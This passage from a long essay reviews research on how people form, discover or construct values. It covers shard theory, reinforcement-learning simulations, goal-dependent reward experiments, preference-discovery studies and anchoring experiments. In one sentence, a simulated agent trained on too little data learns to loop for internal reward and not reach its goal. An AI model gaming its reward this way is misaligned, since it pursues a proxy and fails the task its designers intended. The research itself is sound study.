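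In an earlier paper, *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), Millgram describes an acquaintance called Michelle, who looked after plants in offices. One of her trees had lost almost all its leaves, and she tried to revive it because a replacement would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it and applied rooting hormone, and was thrilled when it recovered. She came to want to care for trees, and then to bring other living things back to health too, and decided that her next job would involve this kind of work.

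Millgram rejects the suggestion that Michelle had wanted pleasure all along and had only learned that trees were a way to get it. He thinks this misunderstands pleasure. Someone who looks in the refrigerator to find out whether there is milk, and sees some, feels convinced that there is. The feeling is a sign that she has found out, not what she was looking for. For Millgram, pleasure is likewise an immediate judgement that what one is experiencing is desirable. Making pleasure the goal would be like seeking out persuasive salesmen in order to acquire convictions.

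Millgram also objects to explaining every change of mind by a more general desire in the background. If someone wants a blender and then decides on a food processor, one could say that she really wanted an impressive kitchen appliance. But if she then buys expensive spices instead, the background desire has to become something like a desire for excitement in the kitchen. Each change makes the desire vaguer, and it may end up as a desire for happiness or pleasure, which would help little in predicting what she will buy. The same problem arises for a defender of the generalising model who explains a new taste for black coffee by a long-standing love of alertness.

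In a review of the book, Buckareff considers a drinker who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. One objection is that he may only have predicted that he will enjoy the next pint, and combined this prediction with a desire for that sort of beer. Millgram accepts that some cases work like this. But the explanation requires a desire that fits what the person has learned, and Millgram argues that people won't have such a desire in a new area of life. Buckareff is unsure whether this answers the objection.

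Feature-based theories give the critic a stronger reply, because a desire can apply to trees without being about trees. Michelle said that she enjoyed the challenge, and she may well have enjoyed other challenges before. We can't tell from her story whether she acquired a new end or found a new way to pursue an old one.

Millgram also differs from Pope and Turner in treating pleasure as evidence that something is desirable. This evidence can be misleading, as Millgram thinks it is for a drug addict. On this view, reviving trees could have been worthwhile for Michelle before she ever enjoyed it. In shard theory, reward builds a drive whether or not the drive's object is worth having.

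### Values that outlast their rewards

Under the simple update rule, a value fades without continued reward. If the learning rate is 0.2, a good worth 1 to someone is worth only 0.11 after ten tries without reward. Yet people often keep up behaviour they learned from a parent's praise long after the praise stops.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner studied this problem with simulated agents that moved around a five-by-five grid containing three obstacles and a green square. Each forward move carried a penalty of 0.045. For the first half of training, a simulated caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the square, enough to offset the penalties for almost nine forward moves. Once the caregiver left, forward moves brought only penalties, and an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped reaching the square.

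Another agent had an extra neural network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. Its total reward was

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward or cost from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, Rᵢ is the network's prediction of that reward, and P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is absent. After the caregiver left, the prediction took the place of the real reward. The agent went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

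To test generalisation, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents for 6,000 episodes with a caregiver and one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and let the agents learn from internal rewards for another 6,000 episodes with five obstacles. They compared these agents with some that stopped learning after the first stage and others that kept getting the caregiver's real rewards. The agents that stopped learning still coped with some of the harder grids, but those with internal rewards did significantly better. Agents with internal rewards and agents with real rewards did not differ significantly (p = 0.32), though with only ten runs in each condition, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. A test on several hand-designed grids gave similar results.

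Rong and Kleiman-Weiner had expected the reward network to have an easier task than the part of the agent that chose its actions. The network only had to judge one action in one situation, while the agent had to get a whole sequence of actions right. An agent that could still recognise success in an unfamiliar grid could use that recognition to learn a new route. In another version, the caregiver rewarded an agent when a second agent reached the square, which required the first to move a boulder out of the way. An agent with internal rewards kept helping in new grids after the caregiver left.

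This depended on learning the right reward. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that earned it more internal reward, and it reached the square less often. They also warn that if the caregiver rewarded a simple agent for moving the boulder, the agent would come to value moving boulders for its own sake.

The simulations show that this mechanism can work, though children may not learn this way. The agent acquired a new source of reward, whereas in the simple updating model it would only have changed its estimate of future rewards. However, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built in a desire for social reward, so a defender of the generalising model could say that the agent extended its concern for approval to occasions when nobody was there to approve.

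### When a goal determines what counts as reward

People can also make something rewarding just by adopting it as a goal. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, asked participants to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a "+1". In others, it produced an abstract image. Before each of these trials, participants saw two such images, one labelled as the goal and the other as the nongoal. They could learn from the images even when the goal changed on every trial, so no image had time to build up value through repeated reward.

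However, they learned less well from images than from points. The first experiment, with 54 participants in the analysis, used one to four pairs of images per block, and accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose. Participants recognised the goal image about equally well however many pairs there were, so they weren't simply forgetting it. Molinaro and Collins think people first use working memory, the limited store for information in current use, to judge whether they have met a goal, which leaves less of it for learning which key to press.

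With practice, someone might replace a set of goal images with a short rule, such as "all the goal images are purple". Molinaro and Collins call such a rule a compressed reward function. They tested the idea on 51 participants, using figures that varied in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks, a single feature distinguished goals from nongoals, while in others participants had to consider all three. Each goal image appeared equally often in both kinds of block, but participants learned more accurately when one feature was enough (p = 0.002).

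Four supplementary experiments, two of which reanalysed older data, provided evidence against simpler explanations. Showing goal images more often didn't improve learning by itself, and learning got worse when the same image was sometimes a goal and sometimes a nongoal. When the goal images stayed the same throughout, participants at first learned less well from them than from points, but this difference eventually disappeared. Participants also came to prefer the goal images, though they were initially indifferent to them.

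In the updating model, reward comes before value, but these participants adopted a goal before any image had rewarded them. The generalising model explains this easily. They presumably wanted the goal image for the sake of doing well in the experiment, much as Miriam wanted the flu vaccine for the sake of her health. Their growing preference for the images fits the updating model better.

A compressed rule could also help people generalise, since someone who has learned that purple means success can apply that rule to a purple figure she has never seen. Molinaro and Collins didn't test this, and they suggest checking whether simplified rules lead to mistakes with new outcomes. They also gave participants simple goals in the instructions, so the results may not apply to goals that people set for themselves.

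### Could shard theory explain any set of values?

One can always suppose that some forgotten reward produced whatever a person cares about. Critics also complained soon after the theory appeared that it lacked a precise definition of a shard and a procedure for finding one in a brain or an artificial network.

Defenders of shard theory reply that its assumptions are testable. The theory would be seriously undermined if the brain didn't learn by reinforcement, or if evolution had equipped people with specialised modules for most of their values. They add that the theory limits which influences should appear in which contexts. For example, people have obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, which shard theory explains by past rewards for deference in similar situations, but the theory would make it very surprising if ordinary people became especially deferential around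 chihuahuas.

This example isn't very strong evidence, because most other theories of obedience would predict the same about chihuahuas. Defenders admit that experiments on people are difficult, since the shards a person has now depend on the details of her past rewards and on what she believed when she got them. Nobody has a record of every reward a person has received. The theory is easier to test on animals or artificial agents, whose history researchers can control. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner knew every reward their agents had received, so they could check which behaviour survived when the rewards stopped.

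### Do human brains learn this way?

Some critics think shard theory is right about simple reinforcement learners but doubt that it describes people, because people also learn by imitating others, remembering what they are told and making conscious plans. A plan to lose weight, for example, can stop someone reaching for the juice. The experiments by Molinaro and Collins give this criticism some support, because an explicit goal determined what their participants found rewarding.

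Shard theorists can attribute such plans to other shards. A shard for staying healthy might lead someone to avoid the street with the sweet shop, so that her shard for sweets never becomes active. Shard theorists expect shards that plan ahead like this to gain influence over time. Critics answer that if conscious plans reliably overrode cravings, people would find it much easier to keep to a diet. Both sides accept that plans and cravings compete, but they disagree about whether rewarding experience explains the plans as well as the cravings.

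Personality and many values are partly heritable. This is compatible with people building their values out of their own experience of reward, as long as genes affect what they find rewarding. Byrnes accepts both claims in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. Someone whose brain produces more reward in company will probably come to value company more than her brother does, even if they grow up in the same house. The view can also explain why a dog raised as a child wouldn't develop a child's values. Dogs have different innate rewards and abilities, so they would learn different things from the same upbringing.

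Byrnes also believes that people's personalities depend little on how their parents raised them, except in cases such as severe abuse or neglect. This is awkward for a theory in which children get their values from a caregiver's approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that personality isn't the same as values, or that much of the approval comes from friends and the wider culture.

### Where generalisation starts

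None of these writers denies that people generalise. According to CHAI's summary, reward "upweights and generalizes" the thoughts that led to it. Sotala's concepts are meant to cover many situations.

In the most extreme example, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering to buy Byrnes's spouse a bubble tea if Byrnes presses a button that destroys a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. Byrnes would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. Byrnes has never met an alien, and these may have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they wouldn't trigger the brain's innate detectors for human faces and voices.

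On Byrnes's account, those detectors train a learned model that recognises when other people are present. The model updates only when the detectors find someone there, but at other times it still responds to thoughts of others suffering, which can include aliens. This also explains why compassion doesn't fade when nobody is around, without relying on a caregiver's voice in the head. In the terms of the ice cream example, Byrnes judges the aliens with fixed weights that came from earlier experience with people.

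These writers therefore hold something close to the mixed case, in which old weights apply to new goods and new rewards can change the weights. They differ most from a theorist like Robson over how much depends on the order of a person's experiences. For example, twins named Ana and Bea might have identical inborn reward functions. Ana first tastes chilli in a good curry and goes on to try hotter ones. Bea bites into a raw chilli, hates it and avoids anything hot from then on. She might have enjoyed the curry as much as Ana did, but because she never tries it, no reward corrects her dislike. If shard theory is right, the twins could still have different values in old age.

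## The views that preferences are discovered or constructed

One could reject the choice between extending old values and acquiring new ones in two ways. First, one could say that both twins like chilli, but Bea has never found out. People would then have values before they try a good, as the generalising model claims, but not fully know those values until they try it. A first taste would change only what they know about themselves. Second, one could say that Bea has no settled attitude to chilli and constructs one when a waiter asks, so she had no definite value to extend or update.

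### Reward as evidence

People often talk as though they could be mistaken about their own values. They say they thought they wanted something until they got it, or that they spent years on an ambition that was never really theirs. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell take remarks like these as evidence that people have beliefs about their values and correct those beliefs as they would any others. They contrast this with simpler kinds of learning. An animal's habits can adapt to its surroundings without being about anything, whereas an astronomer's beliefs about a planet can be true or false.

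An agent could pursue almost any goal, whatever the world around it is like, so it is hard to see how a person could learn from observation what she values. Wentworth and Lorell propose that she learns it from reward. On their account, the pleasure of a first taste is evidence about a value, rather than a value itself or the thing that creates one, and the brain treats it like any other evidence.

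Their example is a dish of escamoles, which are edible ant larvae. A diner who doesn't know this tries some, enjoys them and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone tells him what they are. He pictures himself eating squirming larvae and feels disgust, which is a negative reward, so he lowers his estimate of their value. Someone else tells him that escamoles are very healthy. He already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate again, this time without any reward. Finally, he reflects that he recoils automatically from putting insects in his mouth, so he might well have felt disgusted even if nothing in his values counted against escamoles. He therefore raises his estimate part of the way back, though he may still feel queasy.

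Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose the diner starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that eating larvae goes against his values, in which case he would certainly feel disgusted. He also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he has a reflex against insects, which would disgust him four times in five even if his values allowed larvae. When he feels disgusted, the probability that eating larvae goes against his values rises from 20 to 38 per cent. When he then realises that he has the reflex, it falls to 24 per cent.

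The simple update rule can't explain away the disgust in this way. It lowers the value of escamoles in proportion to the disgust, whatever caused it, and doesn't change the value again until the next taste. Blocking is similar to explaining away, since rats that already expect an outcome from one cue learn little about a second. But the rats must learn about the first cue beforehand, while the diner thinks of his reflex afterwards and revises what he has already learned. Wentworth and Lorell regard explaining away as a substantive prediction of their model, and they expect other standard features of belief revision to appear in the same way.

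The escamoles test the prediction better than a temporary aversion would. If soup tastes foul to a woman because she has a cold, any learner that plans ahead could work out that she will want it again once she is well. The diner's reflex is permanent, so he expects to feel disgust next time too, but he raises his estimate anyway. This is a mistake if a value is a prediction of reward, but not if reward is evidence about values. A defender of the updating model can reply that the diner has other rewards in view, such as pride in not being squeamish. To answer that, researchers would have to find people who override a reflex with nothing else to gain, which would be hard to arrange.

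A deeper problem is deciding which rewards to discount. Suppose a woman who loves singing falls ill and finds that singing means nothing to her. She could say that the illness is distorting her rewards, or that she only values singing when she is healthy. Every reward she has received fits both accounts. The diner could likewise decide that a dislike of eating insects is one of his values. What people say about themselves doesn't help much either. People say "I thought I wanted that", but they also say "I used to love that", which describes a change rather than a mistake.

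Wentworth and Lorell use "values" to mean a high-level structure in a person's mind, which can differ from what she says she prefers, what she chooses and what she enjoys. But people can have beliefs about things that don't exist. Wentworth and Lorell mention, in another context, that a confused person can have beliefs about where his dog is when he doesn't own a dog. Similarly, a brain could treat reward as evidence about settled values even if it had no settled values.

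### Tastes that people never find out about

Economists came to the discovery view because people in experiments often choose inconsistently, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which everyone has a stable ranking of goods and knows it. Charles Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) introduced the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but have to discover them through experience. If so, early inconsistency reflects people's ignorance of their own preferences and should fade with practice and feedback.

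Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, review some evidence that it does. In one experiment on gambles, people broke a standard rule of rational choice less often after many repetitions only if they saw how each gamble turned out. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and this gap often shrinks when they trade repeatedly.

Delaney and colleagues were more interested in what people never find out. One of them had avoided celeriac for most of her life because she assumed she wouldn't like it. She liked it when she eventually tried it, and she suspects she is still missing other good vegetables.

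To study this, Delaney and colleagues recruited 646 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had them shop for imaginary fruit. Each participant played 10 or 20 rounds and could buy three or six items per round. Bread was always on sale and always worth 65 points, but only some of the fruits were on sale in any given round. Each fruit had a fixed true value between 50 and 80 points. Participants didn't know this value and saw only a starting guess, which was the true value plus or minus a random number. Once they had bought one unit of a fruit, the software showed them its true value from then on. At the end, they exchanged their points for money.

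Participants tried new fruits quickly at first and then slowed down. By the 20th round they had tried about 87 per cent of the goods, but only half of those who played that long had tried everything. About 58 per cent had found out about every fruit worth more than bread, compared with 26 per cent of those who played for 10 rounds. People with more to spend tried more. Participants were less likely to try a fruit if it was rare, had a low starting guess or appeared next to more attractive ones.

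Participants' starting guesses were about right on average, but by round 20 they undervalued the fruits they hadn't tried by about 15 points each. They bought the fruits they overrated and learned their true value, but they didn't buy the ones they underrated, so they went on underrating them. Bea would be underrating chilli in the same way.

Three quarters of those who played for 20 rounds bought nothing new in the last five. To an observer, they would have looked like people who knew what they liked. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) conclude more generally that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at a person's true preferences. So even if people discover their values, a bad first impression can last a lifetime if it keeps them from trying the good again. Lasting first impressions are therefore evidence against the discovery view only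 when people have had plenty of experience with the good.

The researchers assigned each fruit a true value in advance, so the experiment shows what would follow if people had hidden tastes, but not that they have them. It also made discovery unusually easy, because one purchase revealed a fruit's exact value, whereas one mouthful of celeriac can mislead if it is badly cooked. Even so, in about a fifth of their choices, participants bought a fruit they knew was worth less than another on sale. Some inconsistency is therefore error rather than exploration.

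### Preferences made for the occasion

The psychologist Paul Slovic is closely associated with the opposite view, that people often construct a preference when asked for one. The preference they construct depends on how they are asked and what other options they see. In one study, some people rated a political candidate who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and others rated one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. The first candidate got higher ratings, but people who saw the two side by side preferred the second.

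A believer in discovery could say that the comparison helped, because few people know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot for one district, and the second candidate gave them something to measure it against. To rule out this explanation, researchers need a good that people can experience in full before they value it. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) used a high-pitched scream played through headphones. The scream has no market price to remember, people don't get used to it much, and they can hear it before deciding how much they would need to be paid to hear it again.

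In their main experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of them students, listened to the sound for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would, hypothetically, listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. Then everyone named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, answering three times for each length. After each answer, the computer drew a random price. If it was higher than the participant's price, she heard the sound and earned the computer's price. If it was lower, she heard nothing and earned nothing. The researchers explained to participants that, under these rules, it was in their interest to name their true minimum.

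Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40, and nine rounds of pricing did not bring the groups closer together. Within each group, though, the answers were orderly. Across all groups, people wanted 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 and 66 cents for 60, and the ratios between these prices hardly differed from group to group. An economist who saw only one group would have concluded that its members knew what quiet was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

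They then tested other explanations for the result. Participants might have taken the 50 cents as a sign that, for instance, the sound was slightly dangerous, so the next experiment took the starting price from each participant's own US social security number. It also made the sounds ten times as long and the payments ten times as large. To see whether a market would correct people, another experiment had groups of six to eight bid against each other. The three lowest bidders had to listen and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. A further experiment tested whether people are vague only about money by asking how long they would listen to the sound to avoid drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar.

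| What participants valued | Number of people | First suggestion, low and high | Average answer after the low suggestion | Average answer after the high suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant sound, priced alone | 132 | 10 cents, 50 cents | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| Longer sound, priced alone | 90 | Social security number below or above the median | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| Unpleasant sound, priced by auction | 53 | 10 cents, $1 | 43 cents | $1.30 |
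| First of three different sounds | 44 | 10 cents, 90 cents | 34 cents | 73 cents |
| Sound endured to avoid a nasty drink | 59 | 1 minute, 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

In the auctions, bids within a group converged, but on a figure that depended on the price the group had started with. The order of the sounds also affected the prices people asked. People who priced the 600-second sound first asked $5.16 for it. People who began with the 100-second sound and worked upwards asked $7.15 for the 600-second one, because they had already asked $3.78 for the short sound and had to ask more for longer ones.

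The experiment with three different sounds provides the best evidence that the first number matters more than later ones. For half the participants the suggested prices rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents, and for the rest they fell. By the last sound everyone had considered all three prices, and the rising group had just considered 90 cents. They still asked for less than the falling group, 45 cents compared with 63. If participants had treated the suggestions as information about what such sounds are worth, the order shouldn't have mattered.

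Ariely and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary products. They showed 55 business students some wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories, and asked whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for each. The fifth with the highest numbers were then willing to pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest were willing to pay $16. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. One would expect this consistent ordering if people's preferences depend on the properties of goods, as Dietrich and List propose, but a ranking of properties doesn't determine how many dollars someone will pay.

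To explain this, Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine, and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If she happens to agree to $25 for the average bottle, she can hardly offer less for the rare one. Her first answer could have been any price in her range, but she remembers it and keeps her later answers consistent with it.

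### What the first price left alone

The arbitrary numbers didn't seem to affect how unpleasant people found the sound. At the end of the experiment with social security numbers, participants ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as narrowly missing a bus or dropping an ice cream on the floor. Those with high numbers asked for much more money to hear the sound, but they didn't rank it as any more annoying. Another group chose between hearing the sound and having a finger squeezed painfully in a vise, and the prices they had considered made no significant difference to their choices.

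One could therefore say that these people had a settled dislike of the sound but no settled way of converting it into cents. This description also fits the experiment with the drink, if they also lacked a settled rate for converting seconds of noise into mouthfuls of vinegar. This would preserve much of the discovery view, but it is harder to reconcile with any model in which the brain gives every good a number on a common scale, as the value function and Robson's inborn utility function do. Such a scale fixes all the rates of exchange at once. If V is −3 for a minute of the sound and −6 for the drink, a person should be willing to put up with about two minutes of noise to avoid the drink, whatever anyone suggested to her beforehand.

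In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer gets his friends to pay him for the chance to whitewash a fence. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* describes three studies in which people sometimes had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If that is right, people sometimes construct their view of whether an experience is good, as well as the price they put on it. But the claim covers only some cases, and presumably not very pleasant or very unpleasant experiences such as the scream, which people probably couldn't be persuaded to pay for.

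### How well the sound experiments have held up

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the main sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had considered 50 euro cents asked for 25 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 asked for 20. The 29 per cent difference was a little over half the original one, and chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.25). The difference also almost disappeared without an adjustment, copied from the original study, that counted every answer above 100 cents as 101.

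Many readers took this as a failure to replicate. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) objected in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new experiment was too imprecise to show that. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from below zero to well over 0.6, which would be a substantial effect. Nearly half of the answers in Bologna were 10 cents or less, so a low suggestion had little room to push them lower, and people tend to round such small sums. The length of the sound also made less difference in Bologna than in the original experiment, and relative to the effect of length, the first price mattered about as much as before.

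Maniadis and colleagues warned against drawing firm conclusions from one small experiment. Nobody can compare the two studies more closely, because the original data no longer exist. The effect on prices for the sound is probably real but smaller than it first looked.

Later research has focused on when the anchoring effect occurs rather than how large it is. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to generate a price between €0 and €9.90. Participants said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Those who rolled high numbers asked for €6.07 on average and those who rolled low numbers asked for €5.79, a difference too small to mean much even in a sample of this size.

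Ioannidis and colleagues then pooled 18 earlier studies with their own. When participants could plainly see that the number was random, it had no effect on what they would pay or accept. When the number was informative, or participants might have thought it was, it had a clear effect, which was larger for unfamiliar goods than for familiar ones. They conclude that random numbers influence people mainly when people mistake them for useful information.

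This seriously challenges the idea of construction, because a person who raises her price after hearing "50 cents" would then be learning about the good, though badly. It fits the main sound experiment well, since the researchers suggested the price. It can even explain some of the results with social security numbers, because about a third of the participants in an earlier study thought their number was informative. But it doesn't easily explain why the first of three suggestions should matter most. And only one of the pooled studies had the combination that matters most here, an unfamiliar good and an obviously random number.

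*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis, pools 2,601 results and finds that arbitrary numbers have a large average effect on people's judgements, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. However, it covers numerical judgements of every kind, and an arbitrary number can mislead someone about a fact, such as the length of a river, even if their values are settled.

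*Does choice change preferences?* also reports some evidence against the idea that an arbitrary first choice shapes later ones. In a large experiment, researchers effectively randomised people's first choices between lotteries for money and found no sign that these choices affected what people preferred later. But people choosing between sums of money already know what they want, so this is where they would have the least need to construct their preferences.

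### Whether experience erases the starting point

Discovery and construction make different predictions about two people who start from different numbers. If each is finding out something that was already true of her, and it is the same for both, they should end up in the same place once they have had enough experience. The simple update rule gives the rate. After n tries that all bring the same reward,

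gap between their estimates = (1 − α)ⁿ × gap at the start

With a learning rate of 0.2, three tries cut the gap roughly in half, and nine cut it to 13 per cent of its original size. If instead each of them builds her values from her own earlier answers, the gap should last no matter how often they try the good.

The sound experiments support construction less clearly than they seem to, even though the gap between groups didn't close over nine rounds. Participants heard the sound only when the computer's price beat theirs. After the sample, those who had started from 50 cents heard it about three times on average, and those who had started from 10 cents heard it four or five times. More importantly, Plott's hypothesis requires feedback as well as repetition. By hearing the sound, participants could learn how unpleasant it was, which they already knew, but not whether 60 cents was too much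 to ask. A participant who had asked for too much would have heard nothing and wouldn't have learned that she had made a mistake.

The influence of a random number on what people will pay also fades over time, which neither view in its pure form predicts. Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, found that it weakened over a long period but didn't vanish. According to Ioannidis and colleagues, the participants knew that the number was random but might still have thought it was related to the real price. Part of the lasting effect may therefore have come from a mistaken belief about the product.

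Trading brings people's prices closer together, but this may not be because they are discovering their own preferences. After the participants in Amsterdam had bought and sold wine among themselves, the average distance between a person's price and the average initial price in her group fell from €2.06 to €1.64. If each person were discovering her own taste for wine, we wouldn't expect her price to move toward the average of whichever group she was in. A more ordinary explanation is that the participants were guessing what the bottle cost in a shop and took the others' offers as a clue.

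These results suggest that people have a fairly settled sense of which experiences are better than others, but a much looser sense of how much they would give up for them. The view that preferences are constructed describes judgments about how much to give up well, especially for goods people have never had to price, but it is less convincing as an account of how they rank experiences.

### Can behaviour tell discovering from acquiring?

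If experience did erase every trace of the starting point, that would count against construction, but it wouldn't show that people had discovered their values rather than acquired them. Suppose Bea eats good curries until she likes chilli as much as Ana does. People often come to like a food after repeated exposure to it. Pope and Turner would expect her to order the same dishes as Wentworth and Lorell would, but Pope and Turner would say that reward gave her a new liking, while Wentworth and Lorell would say that she learned from reward about a liking she already had.

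The mathematics doesn't distinguish the two views either. Gershman and Niv showed that the ordinary prediction-error rule can produce exactly the same numbers as a Bayesian estimate of a fixed quantity, given the right starting value and learning rate. We can describe a brain that follows the rule as correcting a belief or as strengthening a desire, and its next choice will be the same.

It would be more informative if Bea ate as many good curries as Ana and still hated them. The twins have the same inborn rewards and had the same experiences until the raw chilli, so if Bea had discovered her dislike, her values must have differed from Ana's before anything had happened to make them differ. It's simpler to say that the raw chilli gave her an aversion. Someone who believes preferences are discovered could still reply that Bea really likes chilli, but the memory of the first bite spoils every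 curry. The diner reasons the same way about his insect reflex. This reasoning can protect the theory from almost any result unless someone can say in advance which reactions count as interference.

How people respond to a change they foresee is another clue. If trying something new could only reveal what a person already values, she would have little reason to avoid it, apart from the trouble or expense. Many people try new foods in this spirit, to find out whether they like them. But Byrnes stays away from cigarettes so as not to end up wanting them, and it would be strange to describe that as refusing to learn about an existing fondness for tobacco. This shows that people recognise the difference between discovering a preference and acquiring one, and act on it, though they could be wrong about which is happening in a particular case.

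Perhaps the most useful question is how many different histories would have led a person to the same value. If Bea would have come to like chilli after almost any normal introduction to it, it makes sense to say that she discovered something about herself, even if her brain stored no preference about chilli beforehand. If she would have liked it only after eating a good curry at the right age, it is better to say that she acquired the taste. Researchers could test this by giving similar people different introductions to the same food and comparing how much they like it after they have all eaten plenty of it. Discovering and acquiring would then differ only in degree, and Bea could discover a taste for mangoes and acquire one for chilli.

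## Whether people can value a good before trying it

The generalising and updating models first differ in their predictions about goods a person has not tried. If every good has its own entry, someone who has never eaten tea jelly or beetroot custard should have no preference between them, however well she knows tea, jelly, beetroot and custard. If she extends values she already has, she should be able to say which she would rather eat.

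Neuroscientists in London offered people these foods in an experiment. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* (Zhang and Coppin, 2018) discusses the experiment alongside other research on memory and choice.

### Tea jelly and beetroot custard

The researchers made 13 new foods by combining pairs of familiar ones, including tea jelly, beetroot custard, pea mousse, coffee yoghurt and an avocado and raspberry smoothie. Nineteen volunteers saw the foods but couldn't taste or smell them. They then lay in a brain scanner and made 78 choices between pairs of the foods, with four seconds to consider each pair. They had agreed to eat the food they chose in one of these pairs, which a computer would select at random, so they had good reason to choose carefully. Another 19 people did the same after tasting a small sample of each food.

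People who hadn't tasted the foods chose about as consistently as those who had. This is hard to explain if people store a separate value for each good that only experience can change.

Consistent choices can still be mistaken. The experiment came closest to testing accuracy in an auction at the end, when the participants had gone five hours without eating. They bid for the foods under a random-price rule like the one in the unpleasant sound experiments. The two groups' average valuations of the foods they had imagined in the scanner did not differ significantly. If the people who hadn't tasted tea jelly had badly overrated it, the tasters would probably have bid less.

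But with so few people in each group, the researchers could have missed a fairly large difference. Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. If half the tasters liked tea jelly more than they had expected and half liked it less, the average bid might not have changed, even though every forecast was wrong.

### How the brain values an untasted food

While participants were choosing, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that often tracks value, reflected the value of the food they chose. So their brains had some estimate of its worth. The researchers used a method called fMRI adaptation to find out where this estimate came from.

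The method, which *Unmasking Latent Inhibitory Connections in Human Cortex to Reveal Dormant Cortical Memories* also explains, relies on the fact that neurons sensitive to a stimulus respond less to it when it is immediately repeated. If imagining tea jelly uses some of the neurons that represent tea, those neurons should respond less to the thought of tea jelly when the person has just thought about tea than when she has just thought about avocado.

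For each participant, the researchers picked two of the new foods whose four ingredients that person liked. Participants tasted the ingredients separately, then learned which abstract pink shape went with each ingredient and each new food. In the scanner, they saw one shape after another and imagined the look, texture, taste and smell of the matching food. They did this 240 times in each of three 20-minute sessions, and occasionally answered a question such as whether the last food was salty.

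In the first session, participants who hadn't tasted the new foods showed the pattern the researchers were looking for. Their response to a new food was weaker just after one of its ingredients than just after an unrelated one, both in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. In the prefrontal region, thinking of tea also weakened the response to jelly, although participants had never had the two together. The most natural explanation is that they had imagined tea jelly by recalling tea and jelly at the same time, which linked the two memories.

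This link between the ingredients was stronger in people who valued the new foods more highly (r = 0.47 in the prefrontal region and 0.58 in the hippocampus). How much people valued the ingredients didn't predict the link's strength. Someone can like both tea and jelly but expect to dislike tea jelly, so it makes sense for the combination to have its own value. In the feature formula, this would be an extra feature for the combination, as with sugar and fat. The experiment suggests that people can estimate something like this value before they eat, but it doesn't show that they estimate it well.

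The signs of this construction were weaker in people who had tasted the new foods just once, although the difference in the prefrontal region narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). They also weakened after the first session in people who had only imagined the foods, even as those people got better at the imagination task. The researchers suggest that repeatedly imagining a food can train a stored value, much as eating it would. If so, after an hour in the scanner participants had something like a stored value for tea jelly without ever having eaten any. Neither pure extension of old values nor pure acquisition of new ones allows for this, since the old values of tea and jelly would be producing a new value for tea jelly.

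We don't know what kind of memory people use for this. Zhang and Coppin point out that someone judging a mousse could recall the last one she ate and how she felt about it, or could use general knowledge, such as how much sugar and fat an ice cream cone contains. They cite evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies next to the prefrontal region in this study, represents people's beliefs about the fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins in a food and combines them into an overall value. Combining beliefs this way is very close to the feature formula. A person who relies on particular memories may be less predictable, because her estimate could depend on which meal comes to mind.

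### Ordering from an unfamiliar restaurant

People in a scanner can think carefully about an unfamiliar food such as pea mousse, with little to distract them. Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019) studied choices in ordinary life in *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, using orders from an online food delivery service. Their data, which they also describe in *Exploration in the wild*, covered 195,333 customers and 1,613,967 orders, or about eight orders per customer.

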